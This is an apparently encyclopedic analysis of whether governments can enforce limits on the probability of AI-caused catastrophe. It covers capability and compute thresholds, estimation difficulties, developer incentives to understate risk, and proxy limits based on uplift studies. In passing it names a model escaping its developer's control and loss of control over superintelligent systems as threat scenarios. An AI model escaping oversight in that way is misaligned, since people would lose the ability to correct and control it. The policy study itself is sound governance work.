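# Enforcing probability thresholds for AI catastrophe when the probability cannot be measured

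## What a probability threshold is and what enforcing one involves

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Researchers, company heads and governments have publicly worried that such systems could contribute to a catastrophe, an event that causes very large harm, such as mass deaths. The usual examples are an epidemic started with a model's help, a cyberattack on essential services, and a model that escapes its developer's control. Some researchers want governments to set a maximum acceptable probability for such an event and hold developers to it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the broadcaster NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Critics reply that there is no accepted method for estimating this probability, so no regulator could tell which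 developers had exceeded the limit.

The strength of the reply depends on what the limit applies to and which enforcement steps require the probability.

### Risk and the kinds of threshold

Safety-critical industries usually express risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its likelihood (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). The result is the expected harm, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths comes to 100 expected deaths. A probability threshold instead names a harm of a certain size and limits how likely that harm may be within a stated period, much as numerical limits for aircraft and nuclear plants do. Probability thresholds are often called "risk thresholds" in the literature, a term that also covers limits on expected harm.

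AI developers mostly use thresholds based on something other than probability. A capability threshold is a level of ability, shown in tests, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, above which a model gets closer scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, compares both with probability thresholds. Anyone with the training records can measure compute, but it is a poor guide to harm because better algorithms let smaller models do dangerous things. Probability bears most directly on harm but is the hardest to estimate. Capability falls in between on both counts, which is why the Forum calls it an effective compromise.

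*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' cyber thresholds, whose wording shows how far apart these approaches can be. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its "High" level at a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to help with attacks that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, which is closer to a risk threshold but includes no number.

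Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and neglect the surrounding circumstances, such as who wants to do damage. A test showing that a model gives correct instructions for growing a virus does not establish how many people with a laboratory would follow them.

A limit can apply to total risk, the whole probability that the event happens, or to marginal risk, the amount one model adds. Marginal risk is defined relative to a baseline, and developers do not share one. Ziosi and colleagues list baselines including human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models.

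### An example rule and the choices inside it

Consider the following rule, which is an invention for illustration and not any government's proposal:

> A model may not raise the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people by more than 0.1 percentage points.

It is a marginal probability threshold that sounds fairly precise, but someone would still have to specify the event, the period, the baseline, the cause and the number.

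The event a threshold covers is hard to define precisely. "Human-caused" covers a deliberate release and seems to cover a laboratory accident too, but it is unclear whether an accident counts if the laboratory used a model only for routine paperwork. Someone also has to decide whether to count confirmed deaths or excess deaths, and over how many years. Even a past epidemic may be hard to classify, since investigators still disagree about the origin of Covid-19.

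The threshold covers one year, but models can last longer. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy), nobody can recall them. An increase of 0.1 percentage points a year comes to about one percentage point over ten years. Ten developers might also each release a model at the limit. If the increases add up, the yearly probability rises by one percentage point even though every developer complies.

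The choice of baseline can determine whether a model passes. If ten successive models each add 0.09 percentage points to the risk left by the model before, every model passes when compared with its predecessor, even though together they add 0.9 points. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a possible "boiling frog" dynamic, where the total risk climbs across the industry and nobody detects it. A no-AI baseline avoids the problem, since the second model would fail at 0.18 points, but it becomes harder to reconstruct with each year that people live with AI.

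Cause is where most of the technical difficulty sits. For each route of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

*expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

They then subtract the same product for a world without AI, and add up the differences across routes. A model can add risk through any of the factors. The example rule fixes the third factor at over 100,000 deaths, which leaves attempts and success. Suppose, with made-up figures, that two groups a year seriously try to start such an epidemic and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding. The yearly probability is about 0.2 per cent. A model that raises each group's chance to 1.4 in 1,000 adds about 0.08 percentage points and passes. If the model also leads a third group to try, the probability becomes about 0.42 per cent, an increase of 0.22 points, and the model fails.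 Laboratory studies might help estimate the chance of success, but it is much less clear what study would show whether a third group will try.

Whether a model would cause a catastrophe also depends on who has access to it. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through a developer's servers, lower for vetted customers and possibly higher for published weights. Assessors therefore have to decide whether to judge the model alone or with its safeguards and access controls. If they include the safeguards and controls, they also have to judge how well these work.

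If the threshold were 0.1 percentage points, the rule would allow at least 100 expected deaths a year from each model. No experiment can show whether that is too many. The Frontier Model Forum says that setting such limits means arguing about normative trade-offs, and it wants parties from across the AI industry and beyond to take part.

### What each step of enforcement needs

If a legislature adopted the example rule and a developer wanted to release a new model, enforcement would go roughly like this.

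1. The legislature or a regulator fixes the rule. It needs a decision about how much danger is acceptable and a clear definition of the quantity. It does not need a measurement.
2. Somebody estimates how much the model raises the probability. The developer is the obvious candidate, because it holds the test results, and an awkward one, because it wants a low answer. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) includes the warning that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.
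3. The regulator checks the estimate. It can check test results and safeguards without any probability of its own, provided that it has access. For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues would want auditors to see how often identity checks fail, how often users get round monitoring, and how secure the weights are. To check the final figure, the regulator also needs a method for turning all this into a probability, and a reason to trust the method.
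4. The regulator finds a breach. For that, the estimate has to fall on one side of 0.1. An estimate of "somewhere between 0.01 and 1" settles nothing, unless the rule assigns doubtful cases to one side in advance.
5. The regulator imposes a sanction, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the model. This takes legal power.
6. A court may review the decision. The judge does not have to measure anything, but will probably want to know what the regulator's finding rested on.

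A measured probability matters directly when someone makes the estimate, when the regulator checks it and when the regulator finds a breach, and indirectly in court. A capability threshold replaces the probability with a test result at those same points and leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

The sanction can fail for reasons unrelated to measurement. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum cyber threshold based on whether a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. They call it "verifiable now but not yet enforceable" because no oversight body can compel the audits and punish unsupported claims. They point out that California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. Missing enforcement powers are therefore a problem for nearly every kind of threshold, including probability thresholds, and legislation could solve it.

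A regulator also cannot check compliance by waiting to see what happens. An extra 0.1 percentage points a year means, on average, one additional epidemic in a thousand years. Ten years without an epidemic after a release would give almost no evidence about whether the model complied, and an epidemic in the first year would not prove a breach.

### Three meanings of "cannot be measured"

People who say that the probability of an AI catastrophe "cannot be measured" may have quite different problems in mind.

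One difficulty is the lack of past events to count. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such record exists for AI-assisted epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The Frontier Model Forum cites the lack of historical data as a reason that risk is harder to estimate for AI than for aviation. Estimates can still be imprecise when events are frequent. Cybercrime happens constantly, yet Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of its worldwide cost of 500 billion dollars a year with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion.

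Another is that there is no validated model, meaning a calculation whose predictions have been checked against outcomes. With one, the absence of past catastrophes would matter less, because an assessor could estimate the probability of a rare event from the probabilities of the more common events that lead to it. The Forum says such a model is difficult to build because AI may fail in unprecedented ways and its interactions with society are hard to model. The formula of attempts, success and harm is a model in the ordinary sense, but Anterola and colleagues stress that the values they put into it for cyber risk are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological risk, the subject of the example rule, they judged the evidence too thin to support any numerical floor.

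The remaining problem is that no procedure exists that two competent assessors would agree on. Company heads have given different numbers. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), a press article, attributes 25 per cent to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 per cent to Elon Musk and 10 per cent to Sundar Pichai of Google. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports researchers' estimates of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and "sometimes far higher". These are personal judgements, with no sign that everyone had the same event and period in mind, so they do not show how much trained assessors would differ if they all assessed the example rule using the same file.

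These problems can occur separately, and they matter differently to a regulator. Governments penalise carmakers on the basis of laboratory emissions tests that ordinary driving does not match, and the system works because two laboratories running the same test get about the same answer. An agreed procedure can therefore make a rule enforceable even when the figure is only roughly right, but whether the rule protects anybody depends on validation. Conversely, a sound model might leave so many inputs to judgement that two honest assessors reach estimates on opposite sides of 0.1.

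### Where things stand

The main international text on AI thresholds is the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a framework stating when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below the thresholds. A company may define its thresholds by capability or by estimated risk. Most chose capability. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) complain that the companies have largely set these limits for themselves,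 and want governments, academics and civil society to share in setting them.

At Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government. In January 2026 *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds existed. By late November 2026 no government appeared to have set a maximum probability for an AI catastrophe. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published that month by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first among the gaps in British regulation. Australia announced a mandatory regime in the same month but left definitions, thresholds and penalties for later, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The numbers in American laws and bills,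 such as 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, describe severity rather than probability.

Researchers have been more willing to name figures. In the same press article, Russell starts from an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown of one in ten million a year and reasons to an acceptable chance of human extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Anterola and colleagues compare AI-enabled cyber harm with a limit on expected harm of one billion dollars a year, which they adapt from SB 53. Russell doesn't give a period for the extinction figure. If he means per year, then with about eight billion people alive it allows between 8 and 80 expected deaths annually, which is 1.25 to 12.5 times stricter than the invented rule's 100 for a single model.

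## The case that such a threshold cannot be enforced

A legislature can choose a limit by deciding how much danger to accept. The objection is that nobody can reliably estimate the danger to compare with that limit. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, recently called a 10 per cent chance of AI catastrophe "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". If Hinton is right about the second part, a regulator enforcing a limit of 0.1 percentage points has no sensible estimate to compare with it.

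Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument most fully in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a policymaker who acts on a forecaster's number must be able to explain where it came from. The explanation matters more when the policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on publishing model weights, which would require some companies and users to give up a real benefit because of a speculative risk.

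### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways in which a forecaster can persuade a sceptic, and they think all three fail for AI.

Inductive probability estimates rely on a reference class, a group of similar past cases. An insurer, for example, uses accidents among similar drivers. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20 per cent or so. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For human extinction through AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about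 whether somebody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

Deduction estimates a probability from a trusted model of how the event comes about. This works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and worked out how an impact's frequency depends on its energy, and they extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. They then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The method works because the system is purely physical. The uncertainties in AI are about technological progress and governance, for which nobody has an equivalent model. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. Even if that assumption were right, it would not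 show whether anybody could control the resulting AI.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, a subjective estimate still has to rest on past cases or a model, but the forecaster doesn't have to explain which. They looked at the reasons participants gave in a large 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, where the high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates from practised forecasters. Few participants had used a quantitative model, and most were speculating much as anyone else does when discussing superintelligence.

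The essay is about extinction, but the example rule is about an epidemic. Past epidemics, laboratory accidents and attempts at biological terrorism provide some evidence for induction. But they all happened without a capable model, and the rule concerns the difference that the model makes. Deduction can use the formula of attempts and success, but the formula covers only the routes that an assessor has thought of, so the total omits the risk from any other route, however dangerous.

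### Whether a track record could help

People often trust forecasters who have been right before, even if those forecasters cannot fully explain their numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of predicting elections is no evidence of skill in predicting AI catastrophe, and that ordinary scoring would not expose a forecaster who overstates rare risks.

They support the second claim with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, each would need to make about a hundred million predictions before F had a 95 per cent chance of the better record.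 Under the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, each would need to make about a trillion.

G's floor is ε = 0.01. F and G differ only on events whose probability is below the floor, which are a fraction ε of all events. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it shrinks to ε² and ε³. The scores' variance from chance is about 0.1 regardless of the floor, so the number of predictions needed to detect the advantage grows as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, or 10⁸ and 10¹² at this floor.

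These figures depend heavily on the set-up. F and G predict different events, and chance differences between those events swamp a tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1 per cent, a rough calculation on otherwise similar assumptions puts the number of questions needed at about a thousand under either score. That is a lot of work but not an absurd amount. But the questions would have to be about events such as dam failures and rare diseases, and somebody would still have to argue that skill at predicting those carries over to AI. So the argument about track records seems to rest mostly on the missing reference class, and much less on the figure of a trillion.

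### Problems that capability tests share

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applies measurement theory to the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels by their capabilities. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), she treats the policy as a measurement model that uses observable evidence, such as test results, as a proxy for the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. A measurement model needs validity, meaning that the levels track the risk, and reliability, meaning that different evaluators assign the same level.

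Kasirzadeh finds six weaknesses in the policy, several of which would apply equally to a probability threshold. The policy covered harm "directly caused by an AI model", which leaves out a model that helps to start an arms race or makes an existing weakness worse. It judged models one at a time, although an attacker might combine several that are each safe alone. It gave no rigorous justification for defining a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh asks why the cut-off should be 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and warns that a developer could lobby for the higher figure to keep its model in a lower class. The policy had not yet defined its highest safety levels. It relied on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but this cannot cover every use. It also needed a way to hold a developer responsible for rating a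 dangerous model as safe.

Anthropic's policy used capabilities, so her criticism weakens the hope that dropping probabilities would avoid the measurement problem. With capability tests, someone still has to argue separately that an ability is dangerous, whereas a probability estimate already includes that argument.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts part of this. Its 2025 brief lists how to determine that a threshold has been crossed as an open question for every type of threshold. The Forum objects to probability thresholds on practical grounds, and writes that they could give decisions a more direct foundation "if and when" robust estimation methods exist.

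### A limit rewards low estimates

Even if the probability could be estimated roughly, a hard limit would make the estimates worse, because the developer gains from a low estimate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list this incentive among the main arguments against such thresholds.

A developer could pass the example rule with little dishonesty. In the earlier illustration, a model added 0.08 percentage points of risk if two groups a year attempted an attack, and 0.22 if the model drew in a third. The developer passes by assuming that the third group stays away, and nobody can prove that assumption wrong. It can also choose a riskier baseline, leave out a doubtful route of attack, or commission five assessments and submit the lowest. Each choice could be defensible on its own. An outside assessor who depends on developers for work also has an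 incentive to keep the estimate low, though a weaker one.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the opposite bias, that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high. They argue that people who think AI could end the world are more likely to go into AI safety or to forecast AI risk, and that scoring rules penalize a forecaster far more for calling a rare event impossible than for overstating its probability. Both worries can be right, since public forecasts may be too high while the estimates in a developer's compliance file are too low. A regulator could not assume that the two errors cancel out.

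A capability threshold also gives a developer reasons to want a weak result, and a developer can test a model half-heartedly. But a regulator with access can repeat the test, whereas repeating a judgement about how many groups will attempt an attack only produces another judgement. Koessler and colleagues count it in favour of a risk threshold that it prevents motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, since that is fixed beforehand. This is true, but the developer still has the same motive, and the estimate is now the only thing it can distort.

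### Companies know the models, governments know the attackers

Different parties hold the information needed to estimate the two factors in the example rule. The developer has the test results, usage records and details of safeguards needed to estimate how far a model raises a group's chance of success. Police and intelligence services assess how many groups might try and how competent they are. A developer that assumes two groups may pass its own assessment in good faith while an intelligence service knows of a third.

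Kasirzadeh notes that red-teaming depends on the testers' expertise and creativity, which may not match those of malicious actors. A company that doesn't know who the attackers are has trouble recruiting testers who resemble them.

Legislation could deal with part of this by requiring developers to give their results to the government, which would do the multiplication. Companies may resist, since private-sector participants in the expert survey described below were much less supportive than the rest of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (an average of 0.5 against 1.33, on a scale from −2 to 2). Sharing information from government to companies is harder, because a government will rarely show a company secret files on would-be terrorists. A developer might then learn that its model breaks the rule without being able to see why or predict whether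 its next model will too. The files also record only what people have done so far, and there is no record of how many more would try because a new model exists.

This argument is about who can make the estimate, and it doesn't show that the estimate is impossible. A joint assessment by officials and company staff would partly answer it.

### Two assessors, two verdicts

Enforcement could also be unfair even if nobody were biased, because it could treat like cases differently. If one assessor puts a model at 0.08 percentage points and another puts an almost identical model at 0.22, one company sells its product and the other pays a fine. This is Kasirzadeh's reliability problem, and here it leads to a penalty. A court reviewing the fine would probably want to know why the two companies were treated differently.

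Even modest disagreement among assessors would make verdicts unreliable. Suppose their estimates are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with the median at the true value and about two thirds within a factor of three of it. A model that truly adds 0.05 points, half the limit, would still fail about 26 per cent of the time, and one that adds 0.2, double the limit, would pass equally often. Two independent assessors would reach opposite verdicts on either model in about 39 per cent of cases. The spread assumed here is small compared with the gaps between published forecasts of AI catastrophe.

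A regulator could restore consistency by prescribing one method for everybody or by sending every case to the same panel. But as with the carmakers' emissions tests, consistent verdicts would protect people only if the method were roughly right.

### What experts said in 2024

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford put many of these points to a wider group for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 experts, 268 of them from the OECD's own network and 111 other AI researchers. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 took part and rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings that bear on enforcement:

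| Statement, shortened | Average |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company that exceeds a risk threshold should scrutinise the system further before release | 1.49 |
| Government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below risk thresholds | 1.44 |
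| The lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
| Because estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

The experts agreed that reliable methods are lacking but still wanted risk thresholds to play a part in decisions. They were lukewarm about making thresholds quantitative, with 32.2 per cent neither agreeing nor disagreeing, the largest neutral share for any statement. The enforceability rating measures agreement that authorities should be able to enforce thresholds, though some participants may have read the statement differently. It doesn't show that 166 experts think enforcement is feasible.

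The average of zero on strict rules is the most relevant result and the hardest to interpret, because it can come from two opposed camps or from many people without a view. The statement also gave one reason for its conclusion, so experts who opposed strict rules for other reasons might have hesitated to agree. At the least, the experts as a group didn't endorse the critics' conclusion, even though they accepted its main premise.

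The sample was small, and participants could skip questions. The organisers did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are. A public consultation held alongside the survey drew 45 participants, one of whom wrote of risk thresholds that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

### Critics who would regulate differently and critics who reject the framing

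Some people who doubt probability thresholds want strong rules of another kind. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under their plan, the risk estimate is used to write the rule, and an error at that stage affects every developer equally. An inspector who later checks compliance needs only the test result. The estimate must still be good enough to put the capability threshold in roughly the right place. Support for basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds also varies. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, private-sector participants were about neutral on the idea (−0.08), while the others mildly favoured it (0.70).

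Others object to the whole discussion of p(doom), the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Two long-time defenders of technological progress, writing in Breakthrough Journal in 2026, call themselves "skeptical of p(doom) discourse". They consider the concept of misalignment incoherent because people apply it both to models that follow harmful instructions and to models that ignore harmless ones. They also complain that safety research dwells on extinction. Their example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war might kill hundreds of millions of people.

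The philosopher Carissa Véliz is sceptical for a different reason. In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), she says that predictions are guesses influenced by what the forecaster wants, and that they vary so much "because we are clueless". Yet she also thinks the lower estimates, from people with good forecasting records, are probably nearer the truth, which seems to imply that some estimates are better than others.

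Someone can reject p(doom) and still accept the example rule. The writers in Breakthrough Journal accept that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, that developers and governments must account for this, and that analysts should examine the actual pathways to catastrophe. An epidemic that somebody starts with a model's help is one such pathway, and 100,000 deaths is far short of extinction. The writers might well still object to the 0.1, because they oppose seemingly precise claims built on weak assumptions, and a made-up number of terrorist groups would be a weak assumption.

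### How far the argument reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability, or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. Their argument is empirical, and they allow that the estimates could in theory improve. In 2026 they reposted the essay in AI as Normal Technology under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They judged that the estimates were no more rigorous than two years before, and repeated that the problem was specific to existential risk from AI.

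They also ask for less justification when less is at stake. They say forecasts of AI's economic effects can guide preparations for job losses without satisfying every reasonable person. The same reasoning permits some uses of a catastrophe estimate. If an estimate above 0.1 points led only to more testing, a developer would lose some weeks and money to a mistaken estimate, whereas under the example rule it would lose the product. The survey participants made a similar distinction when they strongly supported further scrutiny above a risk threshold but had no collective view on strict rules.

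Even a strict rule might be enforceable when all the estimates fall far to one side of the limit. If every competent assessor put a model between 5 and 20 percentage points, their disagreement would not affect the verdict under a limit of 0.1 points. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these estimates are still guesses, and that assessors from the same circles may share the same error. That reply is strong for loss of control over a superintelligent system but weaker for the epidemic, where at least some of the inputs come from laboratory studies.

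*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, responds to deep uncertainty by replacing the single figure with two measures, belief and plausibility. Roughly, belief is how far the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility is how far the evidence leaves it open. When there is little evidence, the two are far apart. A regulator who learned that belief in a breach was 5 per cent and plausibility 90 per cent would have an accurate picture of the evidence but would still have to decide whether to act.

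Not knowing the probability is no reason to decide in the developer's favour. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Tokson (2024) imagines scientists telling the head of an agency that a new technology carries a substantial risk of enormous harm, but that they cannot quantify the risk precisely. He argues that the difficulty of quantifying AI's risks is no reason to put off addressing them. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to act, but through policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

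Narayanan and Kapoor do give a reason for treating the two sides differently. In a note on why they don't consider whether forecasters underestimate the risk, they write that those who call for restrictive policies must justify their probabilities. That is a view about who should bear the burden of proof, and it does not follow from the unreliability of the estimates. A legislature that put the burden on developers could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about induction, deduction and subjective guesses and still refuse to allow a release.

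## Enforcing a conservative proxy in place of the probability

A regulator that cannot reliably estimate a probability can still enforce a limit on something it can measure. If it sets the limit low enough that most mistakes are overly cautious, the measured quantity works as a conservative proxy for the probability. For AI, the usual candidate is a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, and the difficulty is deciding where to set the limit.

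### From a probability to a test score

In the method Koessler and colleagues describe, someone first sets the acceptable risk. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the pathways from an AI model's abilities to the harm. They use it to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit unless the developer added safeguards, and that level becomes the capability threshold. The idea has a precedent in American nuclear regulation, where officials use overall safety goals to decide which general requirements to impose on power plants.

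Koessler and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to model every pathway to harm from a general-purpose technology, and suggest starting with a few important scenarios. This leaves out the risk from other scenarios, which is a reason to set the limit lower. They give the example of American rocket-launch regulators, who used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast) and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A regulator that tests separately for virology, laboratory planning and evading detection would have to divide the example rule's 0.1 percentage points among them, because allowing 0.1 for each could permit a total of 0.3.

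The procedure can also loosen a threshold. Koessler and colleagues note that limits based on the mere possibility of harm can be too strict because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to inform the capability threshold but not determine it, mainly because the estimates are unreliable. They would also consult expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several independent layers of protection. A company could even keep a capability threshold that allows too much risk by its own estimate, because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. That is a lot of discretion to give a company, which will find it easiest to distrust the estimates that cost it money. It would be safer to give the same discretion to a regulator that had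 to publish its reasons.

They would also give the estimate a limited direct role. If a model's estimated risk passed the limit, the developer might have to notify its board or the regulator, either of which could have a veto, or have outsiders run further tests. This gives some protection if the capability threshold is set in the wrong place.

### Three analysts and a cautious regulator

Suppose a regulator wants to turn the example rule into a limit on a model's score on a 0-to-100 test of practical virology problems. It consults three analysts. All of them start from the earlier illustration, in which two groups a year try to start an epidemic and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding. A model reaches the rule's limit of 0.1 percentage points when it raises each group's chance to about 1.5 in 1,000.

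One analyst thinks a model scoring 60 would be useful enough to persuade another group to try, which would use up the 0.1 points even if no group's chance of success improved. A second expects no new group to try, but thinks the chance of success would reach 1.5 in 1,000 at a score of 75. The third doubts that skill at written problems carries over to laboratory work and chooses a score of 90.

The regulator takes the lowest answer, 60. It subtracts five points because testers may not bring out everything a model can do, and five more because a model can improve between tests, for instance when someone connects it to better tools. It therefore requires safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more.

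If the analyst who said 75 was right, models scoring between 50 and 74 carry safeguards that the rule did not require. The safeguards arrive 15 months early if the best models gain five points every three months. If people send these models ten million legitimate biology questions a month and the safeguards wrongly block 1 per cent, 1.5 million questions will go unanswered in that time, including some from people working on vaccines.

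A regulator that started safeguards at 75 would avoid this cost but take a different risk. The table compares the two policies at the same assumed rate of progress.

| Score at which models really breach the rule | Safeguards start at 50 | Safeguards start at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3 months late | 18 months late |
| 60 | 6 months early | 9 months late |
| 75 | 15 months early | on time |
| 90 | 24 months early | 9 months early |

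At 0.1 percentage points a year, nine months without safeguards comes to at least 75 expected deaths from a single model. The regulator has to weigh the deaths expected from too little caution against the 1.5 million questions blocked by too much, without knowing which error it is making. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin the more serious and irreversible the harm is. They cite the Dutch nuclear limits, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times less likely.

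Taking the lowest answer has its own weaknesses. None of the three analysts proposed 45, and the lowest of three guesses can still be too high. With thirty analysts, the lowest answer would probably fall well below 60 on the same evidence, and one eccentric analyst could set the limit for a whole industry. A regulator could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand to use, say, the tenth percentile of the panel's answers. It would also need to ask what the analysts had already allowed for. If the one who said 60 had made a deduction for weak testing, a further deduction by the regulator would count the same doubt twice.

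### Limits taken from measured uplift

Some proposals don't use the probability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) relies on uplift, which is how much a model improves what people can do. In a typical uplift study, some participants plan a fictitious attack using only the internet, others use the internet and the model, and specialists grade the plans, which are never carried out.

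Raman and colleagues prefer this approach to estimating rare events directly. One of their examples is an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that laboratory accidents could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Other experts heavily contested that estimate. Its two ends differ by about 0.17 percentage points a year, which is more than the whole allowance in the example rule.

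For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would call a model's risk intolerable if, at any stage of an attack, the model did one of the following:

- raised the estimated probability that an attacker succeeds by at least 25 percentage points;
- raised the accuracy or completeness of attack plans by at least 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100;
- brought non-experts at least halfway to the level of experts, provided that the gain was at least 10 points.

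If non-experts score 20 and experts 60, a model that raises non-experts to 40 reaches the halfway point. If non-experts already score 45, reaching the halfway point takes a gain of only 7.5 points, which is too small to count.

The figure of 25 matches Anthropic's "Yellow Line", an internal warning level set at a 25-point rise in accuracy. Raman and colleagues were looking for a "substantial" level, one that is more than detectable but short of "severe", which they equate with a non-expert reaching expert level. They describe the recommendation as provisional and did not calculate it from an acceptable number of deaths.

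How strict the 25-point line is depends on the attackers' initial chance of success. Suppose a model helps the two groups, which each have a 1-in-1,000 chance, with only one stage of their work. If it raises their chance of completing that stage from 50 to 75 per cent, their overall chance rises by half and the yearly probability rises by 0.1 points, which is the example rule's limit. If it raises the chance from 10 to 35 per cent, the yearly probability rises by about 0.5 points. A rise from 5 to 25 per cent would stay under the 25-point line but add about 0.8 points, eight times the limit, unless another criterion ruled the model out. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that starting points differ widely between novices and experts and say that assessors must account for this. Still, a limit that looks cautious compared with expert performance can be lax as a proxy for the probability.

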